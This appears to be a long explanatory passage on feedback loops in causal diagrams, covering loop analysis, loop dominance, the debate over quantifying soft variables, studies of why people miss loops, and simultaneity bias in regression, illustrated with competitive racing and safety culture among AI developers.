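The balancing loop also offsets part of any direct improvement in safety culture. A better culture leads to fewer incidents, which lead to less regulation, which weakens the culture slightly. Joffe and colleagues give the example of a dangerous bend in a road. Engineers redesign the bend to make it safer, but drivers respond by going faster, which removes some of the benefit.

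### What the signs do determine

In the 1970s the ecologist Richard Levins developed loop analysis, a method for working out how much one can conclude from signs alone. Justus (2006) explains in *Loop analysis and qualitative modeling* that Levins thought biologists were too eager to imitate physics. Some were building large models of whole ecosystems that needed more data than anyone could collect, whereas a naturalist often knows which species eats which.

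One question loop analysis answers is whether a system near a resting point returns there after a brief disturbance. Levins defined feedback at successive levels. Level one adds up the effects of each variable on itself, which for racing and safety culture gives −a − c. Level two combines loops that together cover two variables, which gives bd − ac, the reinforcing loop minus the product of the two fading terms. A system is stable if feedback is negative at every level and, in larger systems, also strong enough at the lower levels compared with the higher ones. For racing and safety culture, level one is certainly negative, but level two is negative only if g is below 1, so the signs don't determine whether the pair is stable.

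Ecologists have since worked out exactly which sign patterns guarantee stability whatever the numbers, and very few do. According to *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), even the weaker guarantee that no disturbance grows exponentially requires that no variable reinforces itself, no two variables form a reinforcing loop, and no loop contains three or more variables. Racing and safety culture break the second condition, and almost any useful causal loop diagram breaks the third. A system that breaks a condition would be unstable for some choice of numbers, but not necessarily for its actual ones. The honey bee researchers used sign analysis to check whether a tipping point was possible, and found that one link was enough to remove the guarantee of stability.

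The other kind of question is which way each variable ends up moving after a lasting push, assuming the system settles. The signs are sometimes enough to answer it. Giordano and Altafini (2017) show in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* that if every loop joining two or more variables is reinforcing, the signs alone determine the direction of every response. Racing and safety culture by themselves meet this condition, so pushing racing up must weaken safety culture. This guarantee no longer holds if the system contains even one balancing loop of two or more variables, such as the one through regulation.

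Some predictions hold even then, and loop analysis can identify them. To predict how a push on racing affects safety culture, one lists every path from racing to safety culture, multiplies the strength of each by the feedback among the variables it leaves out, and adds the results. The direct path has strength −d and leaves out regulation, which fades at rate q, so it contributes −dq. The path through regulation includes every variable, so it contributes its strength, ek. The total is ek − dq, which is positive only if ek is larger than dq.

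Repeating this for all nine pairs of pushed and responding variables gives definite answers for seven. For example, tougher regulation imposed from outside always lowers racing and strengthens safety culture in this model. The other uncertain case is the effect of that push on regulation itself, which depends on ac − bd. Suppose b = 1 and d = 1.2, so that changes in racing and safety culture would keep growing without regulation, and the weak regulatory response from the table (e = 0.6) holds them steady. A one-unit push on regulation then lowers racing and raises safety culture by 1.43 each. Incidents fall so far that regulation ends up 0.57 below where it started. An observer who saw light regulation and a strong safety culture might wrongly conclude that regulation had done nothing.

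Justus thinks loop analysis is legitimate but severely limited. It usually can't determine whether a system is stable. It does show which extra facts would settle the question, but the number of facts needed grows quickly as variables are added. It also applies only near a resting point, so it can't describe a jump from mild to intense racing. Users disagree about how similar in size the interactions must be. *Application of loop analysis for the qualitative assessment of surveillance and control*, a paper on animal diseases, assumes that they all have the same order of magnitude. Justus objects to the stricter requirement that they be equal, because it would rule out most of the systems people want to study. Social scientists also use the method. *The web of conflict-related interactions in Colombia* applies it to social and ecological variables and predicts only whether each one would rise,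 fall or stay the same.

### Finding the dominant loop

When a system contains several loops, one of them may account for most of its behaviour at a given time. System dynamicists call this loop dominance, and the dominant loop can change even when the arrows in the diagram stay the same. A population that grows towards a limit has a reinforcing loop through births and a balancing loop through crowding. In Hayward and Roach's example, with a limit of 100, the reinforcing loop dominates and growth accelerates until the population reaches 50. After that, the balancing loop dominates and growth slows.

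Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, propose a way to measure this in a simulation. They first score each link by how much of the change in the effect came from the cause. Suppose z = 2x + y, and in one step x goes from 5 to 7 and y from 4 to 5, so z goes from 14 to 19. If only x had changed, z would have risen by 4, so the link from x scores 4/5 and the link from y scores 1/5. Minus links get negative scores. For a flow into or out of a stock, the score compares the flow with the stock's net change.

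A loop's score is the product of the link scores around it. Its share of the change at a given moment is that score divided by the sum of the absolute scores of all the loops. A loop or group of loops is dominant if its share is at least 50 percent.

A test of the method uses a model of how a new product spreads through a market of a million people, starting with one adopter. Word of mouth forms a reinforcing loop, and the shrinking pool of people who haven't yet adopted forms a balancing loop. The reinforcing loop accounts for 51.2 percent of the change at time 9.5625 and 48.8 percent at 9.625. Growth stops accelerating between those two times, which agrees with earlier analyses of this kind of model.

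Large models make the task harder. According to *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020), Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* model of a city contains 43,722,744 feedback loops. The paper describes a search that is likely to find the strong loops but may miss the strongest. *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure of Feedback* (2020) notes that the method became available that year in Stella Architect, a commercial modelling program.

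Dominance is a different property from gain. In this method, a loop that operates alone scores 1 whatever its gain, and a loop whose variables aren't changing scores 0. If the loop between racing and safety culture had a gain of 0.9 but neither variable was changing, the loop would score 0, even though a lasting push would have ten times its direct effect. The scores also come from a simulation, so their accuracy depends on the numbers used in it.

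### The dispute over putting numbers on diagrams

Many of those numbers would be guesses. System dynamicists have argued since the 1980s about whether to simulate anyway. The best-known exchange was between Geoff Coyle, a British modeller, and Jack Homer and Rogelio Oliva.

Coyle (1999), in *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics*, argued that guesses about "soft" variables, such as customer satisfaction, can do more harm than good. Modellers often represent each influence as a multiplier. Three multipliers of 0.5 reduce a quantity to 0.125 of its normal value. But if only the worst factor matters, the right figure is 0.5, four times as large. Coyle had seen models with as many as ten multipliers, where the same mistake makes the answer about 500 times too small.

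Coyle's main example was a 1977 simulation of the collapse of the Classic Maya civilisation. It was based on an archaeological theory that described a reinforcing loop. When the elite's prestige came under threat, they built more monuments, which took commoners away from farming, reduced the food supply and led to still more monuments. Coyle thought the diagram was useful because it showed that the theory could explain a collapse. But to simulate it, the modellers had to choose values for quantities such as the number of years over which the elite averaged their monument building. They chose 75, for which Coyle found no evidence. In the simulation, about 3 million people died within ten years, and the population was effectively zero soon after 820 AD. But the Maya were still putting up inscribed stones in 889, and millions of their descendants live in Guatemala today.

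Coyle borrowed the phrase "plausible nonsense" for results like this. He accepted that nobody can reliably infer the behaviour of a complex system from a diagram. He claimed that describing a problem well is sometimes all the evidence supports.

Homer and Oliva (2001) replied in *Maps and models in system dynamics* that simulation nearly always adds value. Their main reason, which Homer repeated about twenty years later in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*, was that people can formally test a simulation, for instance against historical records, but not a diagram. Homer proposed grading studies as medical researchers do. A simulation with strong evidence for both its structure and its behaviour could earn an A, while a diagram could earn a B at best. A simulation with weak evidence for both would get a C, below a well-supported diagram.

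Coyle (2001), in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, wrote that he and they largely agreed and differed mainly on how much quantification adds. In *A Possible Method for Assessing The Relative Values of Alternative System Dynamics Models*, he later estimated that a diagram with 50 variables takes about a week and a simulation of the same size a month or more, and asked what the client gets for the extra time. De Gooyert, Bleijenbergh and colleagues, in *Why we do not always simulate*, defend diagrams on the grounds that running a simulation doesn't help researchers learn how the members of an organisation understand a problem.

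For racing and safety culture, the question is usually what will happen, and Homer and Oliva have the better argument on that question, provided the model is run across the whole range of plausible values. Suppose that a and c are 1 and that experts would accept any value from 0.5 to 1.5 for both b and d. The gain could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. A single simulation with b = d = 0.8 would show a system that settles, which is the kind of result Coyle warned about. Running the model across the whole range shows that the system could either settle or run away within the values the experts accept. It also shows that they would need to measure whether bd is larger than ac, although b and d are hard to estimate when each variable affects the other.

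## Why people miss feedback loops

People often leave out the arrow that would close a loop, and so nobody measures its strength. They seem to have more trouble noticing loops than understanding them. Kastens and Shipley (2025), in *Cognitive Analysis of a Systems Thinking Educational Assignment*, observe that beginners follow a loop fairly easily when a teacher explains it step by step, and can reproduce it later in a quiz. They find it much harder to spot a loop that nobody has pointed out. Part of the explanation is habits of thought, and part is the questions people are asked in workshops and the forms they have to fill in.

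### One-way thinking

A cognitive map is a diagram of a decision maker's stated causal beliefs about a particular problem. *Structure of decision* (Axelrod, 1976) set out a way to draw such maps for political leaders from documents and open-ended interviews. Coders turned each claim that one thing affects another into a signed arrow. The method allowed loops, but the leaders' maps contained almost none, as the leaders argued from a policy to its consequences and no further.

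However, the maps record only what leaders said. An official defending a policy in a meeting has good reason to describe its consequences and little reason to mention what drives the policy. So the missing loops are weak evidence about what the leaders believed.

Sterman's experiments are stronger evidence because he recorded the decisions people made while managing a system with feedback. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), 49 people, including MIT students, professional economists and several company presidents, ran the industry that makes machinery for a simulated economy. Each turn covered two years, and the only decision was how many new machines to order for the industry's own use. The industry began in balance, with capacity for 500 units, 450 for customers and 50 to replace its own worn-out machines. In the third turn, customers' orders rose to 500 and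 stayed there. Players could see every variable on the screen and had no time limit.

The loop exists because the industry makes its own machines. A manager who orders more of them to close a shortage adds to the industry's demand, so the shortage grows at first and eases only later. In a typical game, the player ordered 150 units right after demand first rose. The backlog grew, demand climbed to 1,590 units, and the player's orders climbed to 500. When the machines arrived, the backlog cleared, and the industry was left with capacity for more than 1,600 units and demand for only 500.

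The score was the average gap between capacity and demand, so lower was better. The best possible score was 19, the best player got 78, and the average was 591. Only four of the 49 players brought the industry back into balance before the game ended.

A player could see the loop and still fail to work out the right orders, so bad scores alone don't show that players missed it. But Sterman also fitted a simple ordering rule to the players' decisions and ran it, with the average player's settings, in a version of the model where orders no longer affected demand. The industry quickly returned to balance without swings, which suggests the players had been ordering sensibly for a world without the loop. Many players were confused that ordering more machines seemed to widen the shortage.

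In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 rounds of the Beer Distribution Game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. They order beer along the chain without talking to each other. Customers' orders rose only once, from four cases a week to eight, but the factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases. Teams' costs averaged ten times what a simple ordering rule could have achieved. When the players afterwards sketched what they thought customers had ordered, most drew a surge followed by a collapse. Few thought their own decisions had caused the swings, and many said they needed better forecasts.

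Their mistake was partly excusable in a way that the machinery players' was not. Only the retailer saw the customers' orders, and a factory manager really did receive orders that surged and collapsed.

Other studies found similar habits. According to Sterman, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner concluded in 1980, from experiments with rather different tasks, that people tend to think in single strands of cause and effect and so have trouble with side effects. Someone who thinks this way is likely to miss feedback loops as well as side effects. Sweeney and Sterman (2007), in *Thinking about systems*, asked students and teachers at two American middle schools about everyday situations involving feedback, before any of them had studied the subject. Their explanations were often one-way and didn't mention delays. Teachers generally did better, but a quarter of the students performed at the level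 of the median teacher, so people don't reliably outgrow the habit.

Practice may help. In two experiments by Fu and Gonzalez, people performed significantly better at the beer game when they played it repeatedly, which counts against the view that people simply lack the mental ability to handle such systems. However, better performance needn't mean better understanding. Sterman cites a 1978 study in which people got better at controlling a simulated British economy, while their descriptions of how it worked barely changed. Managers of AI companies also can't practice by replaying a competitive race.

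### Learning one pair at a time

Even people who can experiment on a system tend to study it in pieces. Davis, Bramley and Rehder (2020), in *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, showed 30 people three on-screen sliders linked by hidden plus and minus arrows. The arrows had 23 arrangements, including chains, common causes and feedback loops. Every tenth of a second, each slider moved a tenth of the way towards a value set by its causes, with some random jitter. Participants had 45 seconds to watch the sliders, drag or hold them one at a time, and mark each of the six possible arrows as plus, minus or absent. They could change their answers during that time.

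Holding a slider is an intervention, so it cuts the arrows leading into that slider. Someone who holds X at 100 can see whether X affects Y, but not whether Y affects X, because X stays at 100 whatever Y does. Finding a two-way relation takes at least two interventions, one on each slider. Participants made about five interventions per arrangement and spread them evenly over the three sliders.

Participants judged 82 percent of the possible arrows between three sliders correctly, but got all six right only 44 percent of the time. Their rate of getting all six right fell from 79 percent for arrangements with one arrow to 7 percent for those with four. In 82 percent of their mistakes, they added an arrow that didn't exist, compared with the 59 percent expected from guessing. When two sliders were linked only through the third, as in the chain X → Y → Z, participants usually added an arrow straight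 from X to Z. They correctly left out the direct arrow 16 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

The sliders' equations show why this mistake is easy to make. If X is held at 100 for three and a half seconds, about the length of an average intervention, Y rises from 0 to 97 and Z to 88, ignoring the jitter. The clearest way to tell that X affects Z only through Y is to hold Y still while moving X, but participants couldn't hold two sliders at once. The timing still provided evidence, since after one second Y is at 65 and Z only at 26. A statistical model that compared all 729 possible arrangements identified every arrow correctly from the same data. But a simpler model, which analyzed each pair of sliders and ignored the third, best fit 21 of the 30 participants, while the full model best fit only four.

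These overall figures combine loops with chains and common causes, so they don't show that loops are harder to learn than other arrangements with the same number of arrows. They do suggest how judging one pair at a time could distort a diagram with loops.

People can miss a feedback loop when two effects cancel. In the earlier model with regulation, racing erodes safety culture directly but strengthens it through regulation. With d = 0.8, k = 0.5, q = 1 and e = 1.6, the effect through regulation is ke/q = 0.8, as large as the direct erosion. Someone who looked only at racing and safety culture would find no lasting effect, so they would draw no arrow and miss the reinforcing loop between them.

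People can also draw more loops than exist. Suppose the true structure is a single loop, X → Y → Z → X. Each slider affects one of the others directly and the other indirectly. A person who takes every effect as direct will draw all six possible arrows, which make five loops: one between each pair of sliders and one through all three in each direction.

Drawing an arrow backwards can create a loop in a diagram of a system that has none, but mistaking an indirect effect for a direct one can't, because the added arrow runs the same way as the arrows the effect passes along. Suppose racing shortens testing, shorter testing weakens safety culture, and racing also weakens safety culture directly. Reversing that direct arrow creates a false loop. People may also draw a false loop when two variables share a common cause, since variables that rise and fall together can look as if each drives the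 other. The participants who could move sliders to change the variables usually avoided that error, but nobody can hold an industry's level of racing fixed to see what else changes.

### What a workshop asks for

In *Understanding the complex systems driving the perceived obesogenic environment among adults*, D'Hooghe, Inaç and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in two municipalities in Flanders to learn how the local environment contributes to unhealthy eating and too little walking among disadvantaged adults. The 21 participants were seven disadvantaged residents, seven local decision makers and seven people from other local organisations. Each municipality's group met for two sessions of about three hours. The researchers then merged the groups' diagrams into one.

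The merged diagram has eight reinforcing loops and two balancing ones. In one reinforcing loop, a low income makes unhealthy food relatively more affordable, a bad diet damages health, and poor health makes it harder to keep a job. Participants initially found only one balancing loop, in which people with health problems see a doctor or dietician, learn about healthy living and change their habits. The other was found when the researchers were revising their paper.

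D'Hooghe and colleagues offer several explanations, which could all be true. The local environment may really encourage bad habits, with little to counteract them. Participants may have told stories about the problem during the sessions without being systematically asked what limits it. The wording of the variables could also have hidden some balancing loops. For example, in the loop through medical care, the arrow from knowledge to unhealthy eating is a minus. If a group writes "healthier eating" as a separate variable, the arrow from knowledge becomes a plus, and so does every other arrow in the story. Unless someone notices that healthy and unhealthy eating are opposite ends of one variable, the group will miss the balancing loop.

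The loop that emerged late suggests that the first explanation is not enough. It runs through eight variables, from unhealthy habits through medical care, knowledge and social isolation and back to unhealthy habits. The researchers write that their later edits didn't change the causal structure that participants had reviewed. If so, the arrows were already on the diagram, and everyone had approved them without noticing that they formed a loop.

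The exercise that produced the variables may also have led participants to miss feedback loops. They were asked for the main drivers and consequences of unhealthy eating and insufficient walking, which encourages people to treat each variable as either one or the other. The groups recognised that ill health is both, but they could easily have missed this for a less obvious variable.

### Formats with no place for a return arrow

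Some of the most common formats for recording risk can't show a feedback loop, even when the people using them believe one exists. A risk register is a table with a row for each risk, usually giving its likelihood, its impact, the person responsible and the planned response. Racing and weak safety culture would go in separate rows. If a company gave racing 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and weak safety culture 3 and 4, multiplying the two numbers would give each risk a score of 12. Neither row would show that an increase in one risk makes the other worse. Some registers add a column for related risks, but a cross-reference doesn't show which risk affects which, or whether the effect is an increase or a decrease.

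A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through its causes, combining them with AND and OR gates. An unsafe release might require that testers skip a check AND that nobody objects. Beneath the skipped check, an analyst could write "intense racing", and beneath that "weak safety culture". The next cause down would be intense racing again, and the tree would never end. To calculate a probability, the analyst has to stop somewhere and treat either the racing or the safety culture as given. Engineers have to cut a similar loop before they can do the calculation for a power station, where the pumps need electricity and the generators need the pumps' cooling water.

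An event tree runs forwards from a starting event and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. If the starting event is a careless release, one branch might end with a rival rushing its own release. That would make the next careless release more likely, but the tree has a fixed frequency for its starting event.

Directed acyclic graphs exclude closed loops by definition, so they can represent feedback only by repeating the variables at successive times. A fault tree works well for valves if one sticking doesn't make the next more likely to stick, but people can miss feedback when they use the same format for competitors who react to each other.

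Other formats allow loops, including the signed diagrams that Osoba and Kosko (2019) describe in *Causal Modeling with Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, which also record degrees of influence. But people may still not draw the loops. In *Thinking in Terms of Change over Time*, tenth-grade students built computer models of chemical reactions using a system dynamics approach. They got better at explaining change over time but left feedback out of both their models and their explanations.

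### Delays and boundaries

A long delay makes a return arrow harder to see. Racing may take years to erode a safety culture. By then the launch that started the decline is long past, and people look for a more recent cause, such as a new manager. Sterman's players overlooked much shorter delays. In the beer game, the average player took account of only about a third of the beer already on order. In the machinery experiment, the decisions of 27 of the 49 players showed no reliable sign that they considered the machines on order, although the number was on the screen.

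People can miss a feedback loop when each department sees only part of it. A company's sales staff might correctly report that rivals are pushing it to move faster, and its safety staff that tight schedules are weakening the tests, but no one is responsible for tracing how weaker tests then affect the rivals' schedules.

Whether a feedback loop belongs in a diagram also depends on how much of the system the diagram covers. Sterman points out that a single firm in a competitive economy may be right to treat its environment as something it can't affect, even though the firms together create strong feedback. Suppose ten equal developers share a market, and the loop between racing and safety culture has a gain of 0.4. When racing rises by one unit, all ten safety cultures weaken, and together they add another 0.4 units of racing, of which each developer contributes only 0.04. Analysts at one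 developer could reasonably leave the arrow from safety culture back to racing off a diagram of their company. A regulator who copied that diagram for the whole industry would miss a loop that multiplies the effect of a lasting outside push on racing by about 1.67.

People also leave themselves out of the diagram. The Flemish diagram has no variable for local political decisions or investment, even though seven local decision makers took part. If a council responds to residents' poor health by installing benches and improving footpaths, its response forms a balancing loop that the diagram can't show.

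### Loops that aren't there

Even so, one-way thinking isn't universal. The Flemish participants found most of their loops in about six hours, with a moderator asking how the variables were connected. Newspapers also write about vicious circles, virtuous cycles and "doom loops". Kastens and Shipley quote a headline warning that San Francisco could face the biggest doom loop of all. These phrases all describe reinforcing loops. Balancing loops have no equally popular name, which may be another reason people report fewer of them.

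People who look for loops can find too many. In Kastens and Shipley's assignment, students read a popular article that describes a feedback loop without using the term, then draw the loop. Some students added arrows that weren't in the article, and others chose the right variables but drew the arrow backwards. Kastens and Shipley also warn that students may match a new situation to a familiar loop that it only superficially resembles. Almost any two things that grow together can be described as if more of one leads to more of the other.

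A convincing mechanism makes this worse. Kastens and Shipley review experiments by Deanna Kuhn and her students on how people decide what causes what. Schoolchildren, undergraduates, jurors and people in a station waiting room all tended to give too much weight to a plausible theory and too little to whether the effect followed the cause. People could easily make this mistake about the arrow from safety culture back to racing, because its mechanism is easy to imagine.

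Laboratory studies have found that people detect a direct correlation more easily than an inverse one of the same strength. Kastens and Shipley suspect that this makes minus arrows harder to spot than plus arrows, though they know of no test of this in diagrams. If they are right, the loop between racing and safety culture is harder to find because both its arrows are minuses.

### Prompts for finding missing loops

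Modellers can look for missing arrows by asking a few standard questions about a draft diagram. The table applies five of them to racing and safety culture.

| Question | What it could add |
|---|---|
| What makes this rise or fall? (for a variable with no arrow coming in) | Investors fund firms that release quickly, so investment depends partly on racing |
| Who reacts to this, and how? (for a variable with no arrow going out) | Rivals bring their releases forward when a firm with a weak safety culture ships early |
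| What would stop this growing? | Incidents lead to regulation, which strengthens safety culture |
| How has this changed over the years? | Repeated swings suggest a balancing loop with a delay |
| Does the story still work in reverse? | A stronger culture should delay releases and ease the race; if it doesn't, an arrow or its sign may be wrong |

The Flemish workshops used the question about change over time by having participants discuss a simple graph of the problem before they named any variables. The question about limits would have been the most likely to reveal more balancing loops there.

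These questions only produce candidates. Kastens and Shipley recommend checking each arrow by asking whether there is a plausible way for the cause to produce the effect, and whether there is evidence that the effect tends to follow. They also have students write out the story of the whole loop, because people who explain something in their own words often notice and fix inconsistencies.

There is little evidence on how well such prompts work. SERC's *Fostering Feedback Loop Thinking*, a collection of teaching materials, summarises a 2024 field test in which four geoscientists and 17 psychology undergraduates watched a video about causal loop diagrams and then drew loops from popular articles. The undergraduates were notably poor at connecting their arrows to the real system in the article, while the geoscientists were weakest at explaining how the loop affected the larger system. The researchers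 were testing a scoring guide and everyone watched the video, so the results don't show whether the video helped.

*How is systems thinking taught*, a review of 57 studies published between 2000 and April 2024, found that most teaching methods were activities lasting one to a few days. Doing well in such an activity is weak evidence that someone will think to ask these questions at work a year later.

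A useful test would also have to count loops that people report but that aren't there. In a SERC exercise that could serve as a model, students sort 12 short stories into reinforcing loops, balancing loops and stories with no loop. A student who sees loops everywhere would misclassify the stories with no loop. Researchers could test the prompts by giving them to half of the participants and comparing how many real and false loops each half reported.

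## Why correlation misleads when causes run both ways

Suppose someone scores 200 markets for AI products, such as medical imaging and translation, on how hard developers race and how strong their safety cultures are, and finds that the markets with the most racing have the weakest cultures. If safety culture also affects racing, this correlation combines both effects, so it doesn't measure how much racing erodes safety culture. Scoring another 2,000 markets won't separate the two effects.

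### What a regression finds

Take the earlier model at rest, with both variables fading at a rate of 1. In each market, racing R and safety culture S satisfy

R = u − bS

S = v − dR

Here u stands for outside influences on racing, such as funding, and v for outside influences on safety culture, such as legal duties. Both differ from market to market. Suppose that they are independent of each other and have the same variance, σ². Substituting each equation into the other gives

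R = (u − bv)/(1 − bd),  S = (v − du)/(1 − bd).

A regression of S on R finds the straight line that best predicts safety culture from racing. Its slope is the covariance of R and S divided by the variance of R. Because u and v are independent, their covariance is zero, which leaves

Cov(R, S) = −(d + b)σ²/(1 − bd)²

Var(R) = (1 + b²)σ²/(1 − bd)²

slope = −(d + b)/(1 + b²).

With b = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the regression slope is −1.3/1.25, or −1.04. The true effect of racing on safety culture is −d, or −0.8, so the slope is 30 percent too steep. If d is 0, racing has no effect on safety culture, but the slope is still −0.4.

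The regression is right only if v is uncorrelated with racing, R. But in a market with strict legal duties, a stronger safety culture slows racing, so a high v goes with a low R. The slope is therefore −d + Cov(R, v)/Var(R), which is −0.8 − 0.24 = −1.04. Economists call this simultaneity bias. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) derives the same kind of formula for a market in which price and demand affect each other.

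The size of the error also depends on which markets are in the sample, even when the arrows are identical in all of them. If v varies ten times as much as u, the slope is −1.66, and if it varies a tenth as much, the slope is −0.83.

Running the regression in both directions doesn't help. Regressing R on S gives −0.79, when the true effect is −0.5. Putting the two slopes on the two arrows gives a loop gain of 1.04 × 0.79, or 0.82, and a multiplier of 5.7, when the true figures are 0.4 and 1.67. The product of the two slopes is always the square of the correlation, so it can never exceed 1, and this method would never detect a runaway loop. It would also give a gain of 0.2 in the case where d is 0 and there is no loop.

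Geneticists face a more sophisticated version of this problem when they test whether two traits affect each other. They often use genetic variants as outside influences on one trait to estimate its effect on the other, then swap the traits and repeat. Mo and Zhao (2026), in *Identification and Inference of Bi-directional Causal Effects in Mendelian Randomization*, object that the two analyses generally don't form one coherent model of the feedback. A variant chosen because it is associated with the first trait may mainly affect the second, and influence the first only through the second.

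Comparing individual firms within one market would add a further difficulty. Causal estimates from observational data typically assume that nobody's outcome depends on anyone else's exposure (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*), and firms that race against each other violate that assumption.

### Other diagrams that fit the same data

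A common cause can produce the correlation with no arrow between racing and safety culture in either direction. Let F be financial pressure, with the same variance as u and v and independent of both, and suppose that

R = u + F,  S = v − 0.8F.

The covariance is −0.8σ² and the variance of R is 2σ², so the slope is −0.4, the same as when only safety culture affects racing.

| Arrows that exist | True effect of racing on culture | Regression slope |
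|---|---|---|
| Both (b = 0.5, d = 0.8) | −0.8 | −1.04 |
| Only racing → culture (d = 0.8) | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Only culture → racing (b = 0.5) | 0 | −0.4 |
| Neither, with financial pressure affecting both | 0 | −0.4 |

The last two rows call for different policies, because strengthening safety culture from outside would reduce racing in the third case but have no effect on it in the fourth. Someone who had measured financial pressure could tell the two cases apart, because the correlation would vanish in the fourth case among markets under equal financial pressure. Controlling for common causes doesn't remove the error in the first case, which comes from the return arrow.

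The variances and covariance of R and S don't settle the direction either. If u and v each have a variance of 1, the loop in the first row gives R a variance of 3.47, S a variance of 4.56 and the pair a covariance of −3.61. A one-way model in which racing affects culture with a strength of 1.04 matches all three numbers if u has a variance of 3.47 and v has a variance of 0.80. A one-way model in which culture affects racing with a strength of 0.79 also matches them if u has a variance of 0.61 and v has a variance of 4.56. The full model has four unknowns (b, d and the variances of u and v), but the data provide only three numbers. Assuming that u and v have equal variances would rule out both one-way models, but nobody has grounds for assuming that about real markets.

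A diagram without a loop can describe the data perfectly and still be wrong about what a policy would do. The first one-way model predicts that forcing racing up by one unit would lower safety culture by 1.04, and the second predicts no change. In *Structure Learning in Causal Cyclic Networks*, Itani, Ohannessian and colleagues (2010) point out more generally that causal relationships often can't be represented without cycles, even though the distribution of the variables can.

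There is even a second loop that fits. Solving the first equation for S and the second for R gives

S = 2u − 2R,  R = 1.25v − 1.25S.

These are the same two equations rearranged, so no data on R and S could contradict one version without contradicting the other. Read as causal claims, however, the rearranged equations put strengths of 2 and 1.25 on the arrows, for a gain of 2.5. Mo and Zhao exclude such rearrangements by assuming that the system settles, which requires a gain below 1. That assumption is reasonable for traits that have had a lifetime to settle, but for racing and safety culture, whether the system settles is one of the things people want to find out.

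### Balancing loops can hide an effect

The slope has had the right sign so far, but it can have the wrong one if the loop is balancing. If developers race harder the more they care about safety, the return arrow is positive, the first equation becomes R = u + bS, and the slope becomes −(d − b)/(1 + b²). With d still at 0.8, the slope is −0.24 when b is 0.5 and exactly zero when b is 0.8. When b is 1, the slope is +0.1, so racing would appear to improve safety culture slightly while actually eroding it.

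People with diabetes inject more insulin when their blood sugar is high, so high doses and high blood sugar can be correlated even though insulin lowers blood sugar.

Many methods for finding causal structure in data assume that variables with no statistical relation are not causally related. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, discusses how this assumption fails in systems that keep a quantity steady, with the example of the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed. He expects such failures to be widespread. If regulators were very good at keeping incidents at a target level, the number of incidents would hardly vary and would show almost no relation to how hard firms raced.

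### Holding racing or pushing it

Even with the correct arrows and strengths, "the effect of racing on safety culture" can mean two things.

One effect is the change in safety culture when racing is held one unit higher. Suppose a government sets every release date in a market, and sets them earlier. This is an intervention in the strict sense, because safety culture no longer affects how fast firms release. Culture falls by d, or 0.8, and the fall does not feed back into racing.

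The other is the effect of pushing racing by one unit and letting the loop respond. If new investment raises u by one, racing rises by 1/(1 − bd), or 1.67, and culture falls by d times that, or 1.33.

In both answers, culture falls by 0.8 for each unit by which racing actually rises, since 1.33/1.67 is 0.8. For this reason, an outside influence that moves racing alone, which researchers call an instrument, can help to isolate one arrow. The answers differ because one is per unit of actual rise in racing and the other is per unit of outside push, and a push of only 0.6 is enough to raise racing by a whole unit. One analyst could report that racing lowers safety culture by 0.8 units and another that it lowers it by 1.33, and both could be right. The regression slope of −1.04 matches neither effect.

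In a runaway loop, changing a variable has a definite effect only if the variable is then held at its new value. With b = 1 and d = 1.2, holding racing one unit higher lowers culture by 1.2. Pushing racing up by one unit while letting it still respond to culture sets off a change that never settles.

Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, describes how the Norwegian economist Haavelmo dealt with this distinction in 1943. Haavelmo wrote down a loop of two equations, y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂, where each ε collects outside influences, and showed that a is not the slope a regression would find. To explain what a could mean instead, he imagined a government that decides to keep income at a given level. To predict the result, one changes the equation for income and leaves the others alone. Later writers simplified this to deleting the equation or, on a diagram,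 deleting the arrows into the variable.

Researchers took a long time to understand this point. In 1992, the economist Arthur Goldberger said that ax was the expected value of y if x were fixed. The statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that it couldn't be, because ax didn't match the expected value of y among cases where x happened to have that value. Pearl thinks both were right, because the coefficient describes the result of an experiment, which the distribution of the data doesn't contain.

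Some economists reject this reading. According to Richardson and Robins (2014), in *ACE Bounds; SEMs with Equilibrium Conditions* (this Richardson is a statistician, not the system dynamicist), Stephen LeRoy takes the equals sign in its ordinary mathematical sense, so anyone may rearrange the equations, and no particular variable belongs on the left-hand side. He also doubts that one can replace a single equation without disturbing the others. That doubt matters here because a law that fixed release dates would probably also change the standing of safety staff directly, and the effect on culture would then not be 0.8.

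In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger gives a physical example in which the correct causal diagram depends on whether a variable is held fixed or left free to respond. Heating a gas in a sealed rigid container raises its pressure, so temperature and volume determine pressure. Heating it under a freely moving piston makes it expand until its pressure again balances the weight on top, so temperature and pressure determine volume. Both gases obey the same law at rest. Weinberger argues that neither diagram is more correct, and that each describes one arrangement. By the same reasoning, a diagram of a market may need an arrow from safety culture to racing if release dates can move, but should have none if they are fixed.

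He also points out that the answer can depend on when one looks. In a room with a thermostat, turning on an oven may raise the temperature after five minutes but not after an hour.

### Giving each period its own variables

One formal treatment of loops makes time explicit by giving each variable a separate node for every period. Racing in one year affects safety culture in the next, which affects racing in the year after:

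racing₁ → culture₂ → racing₃ → culture₄ → …

When each node stands for a variable at a particular point in time, no path returns to its starting point, because nothing affects the past. The loop becomes a directed acyclic graph, and the usual methods for such graphs apply. Igelström and colleagues note that acyclic graphs can represent feedback in this way.

When people unroll the loop, they also have to say which effect they mean. The table shows the change in safety culture when b = 0.5, d = 0.8, and each effect takes one period.

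| What happens to racing | Period 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting push of one unit | 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −1.12 | −1.12 | −1.25 | −1.33 |
| Held one unit higher throughout | 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
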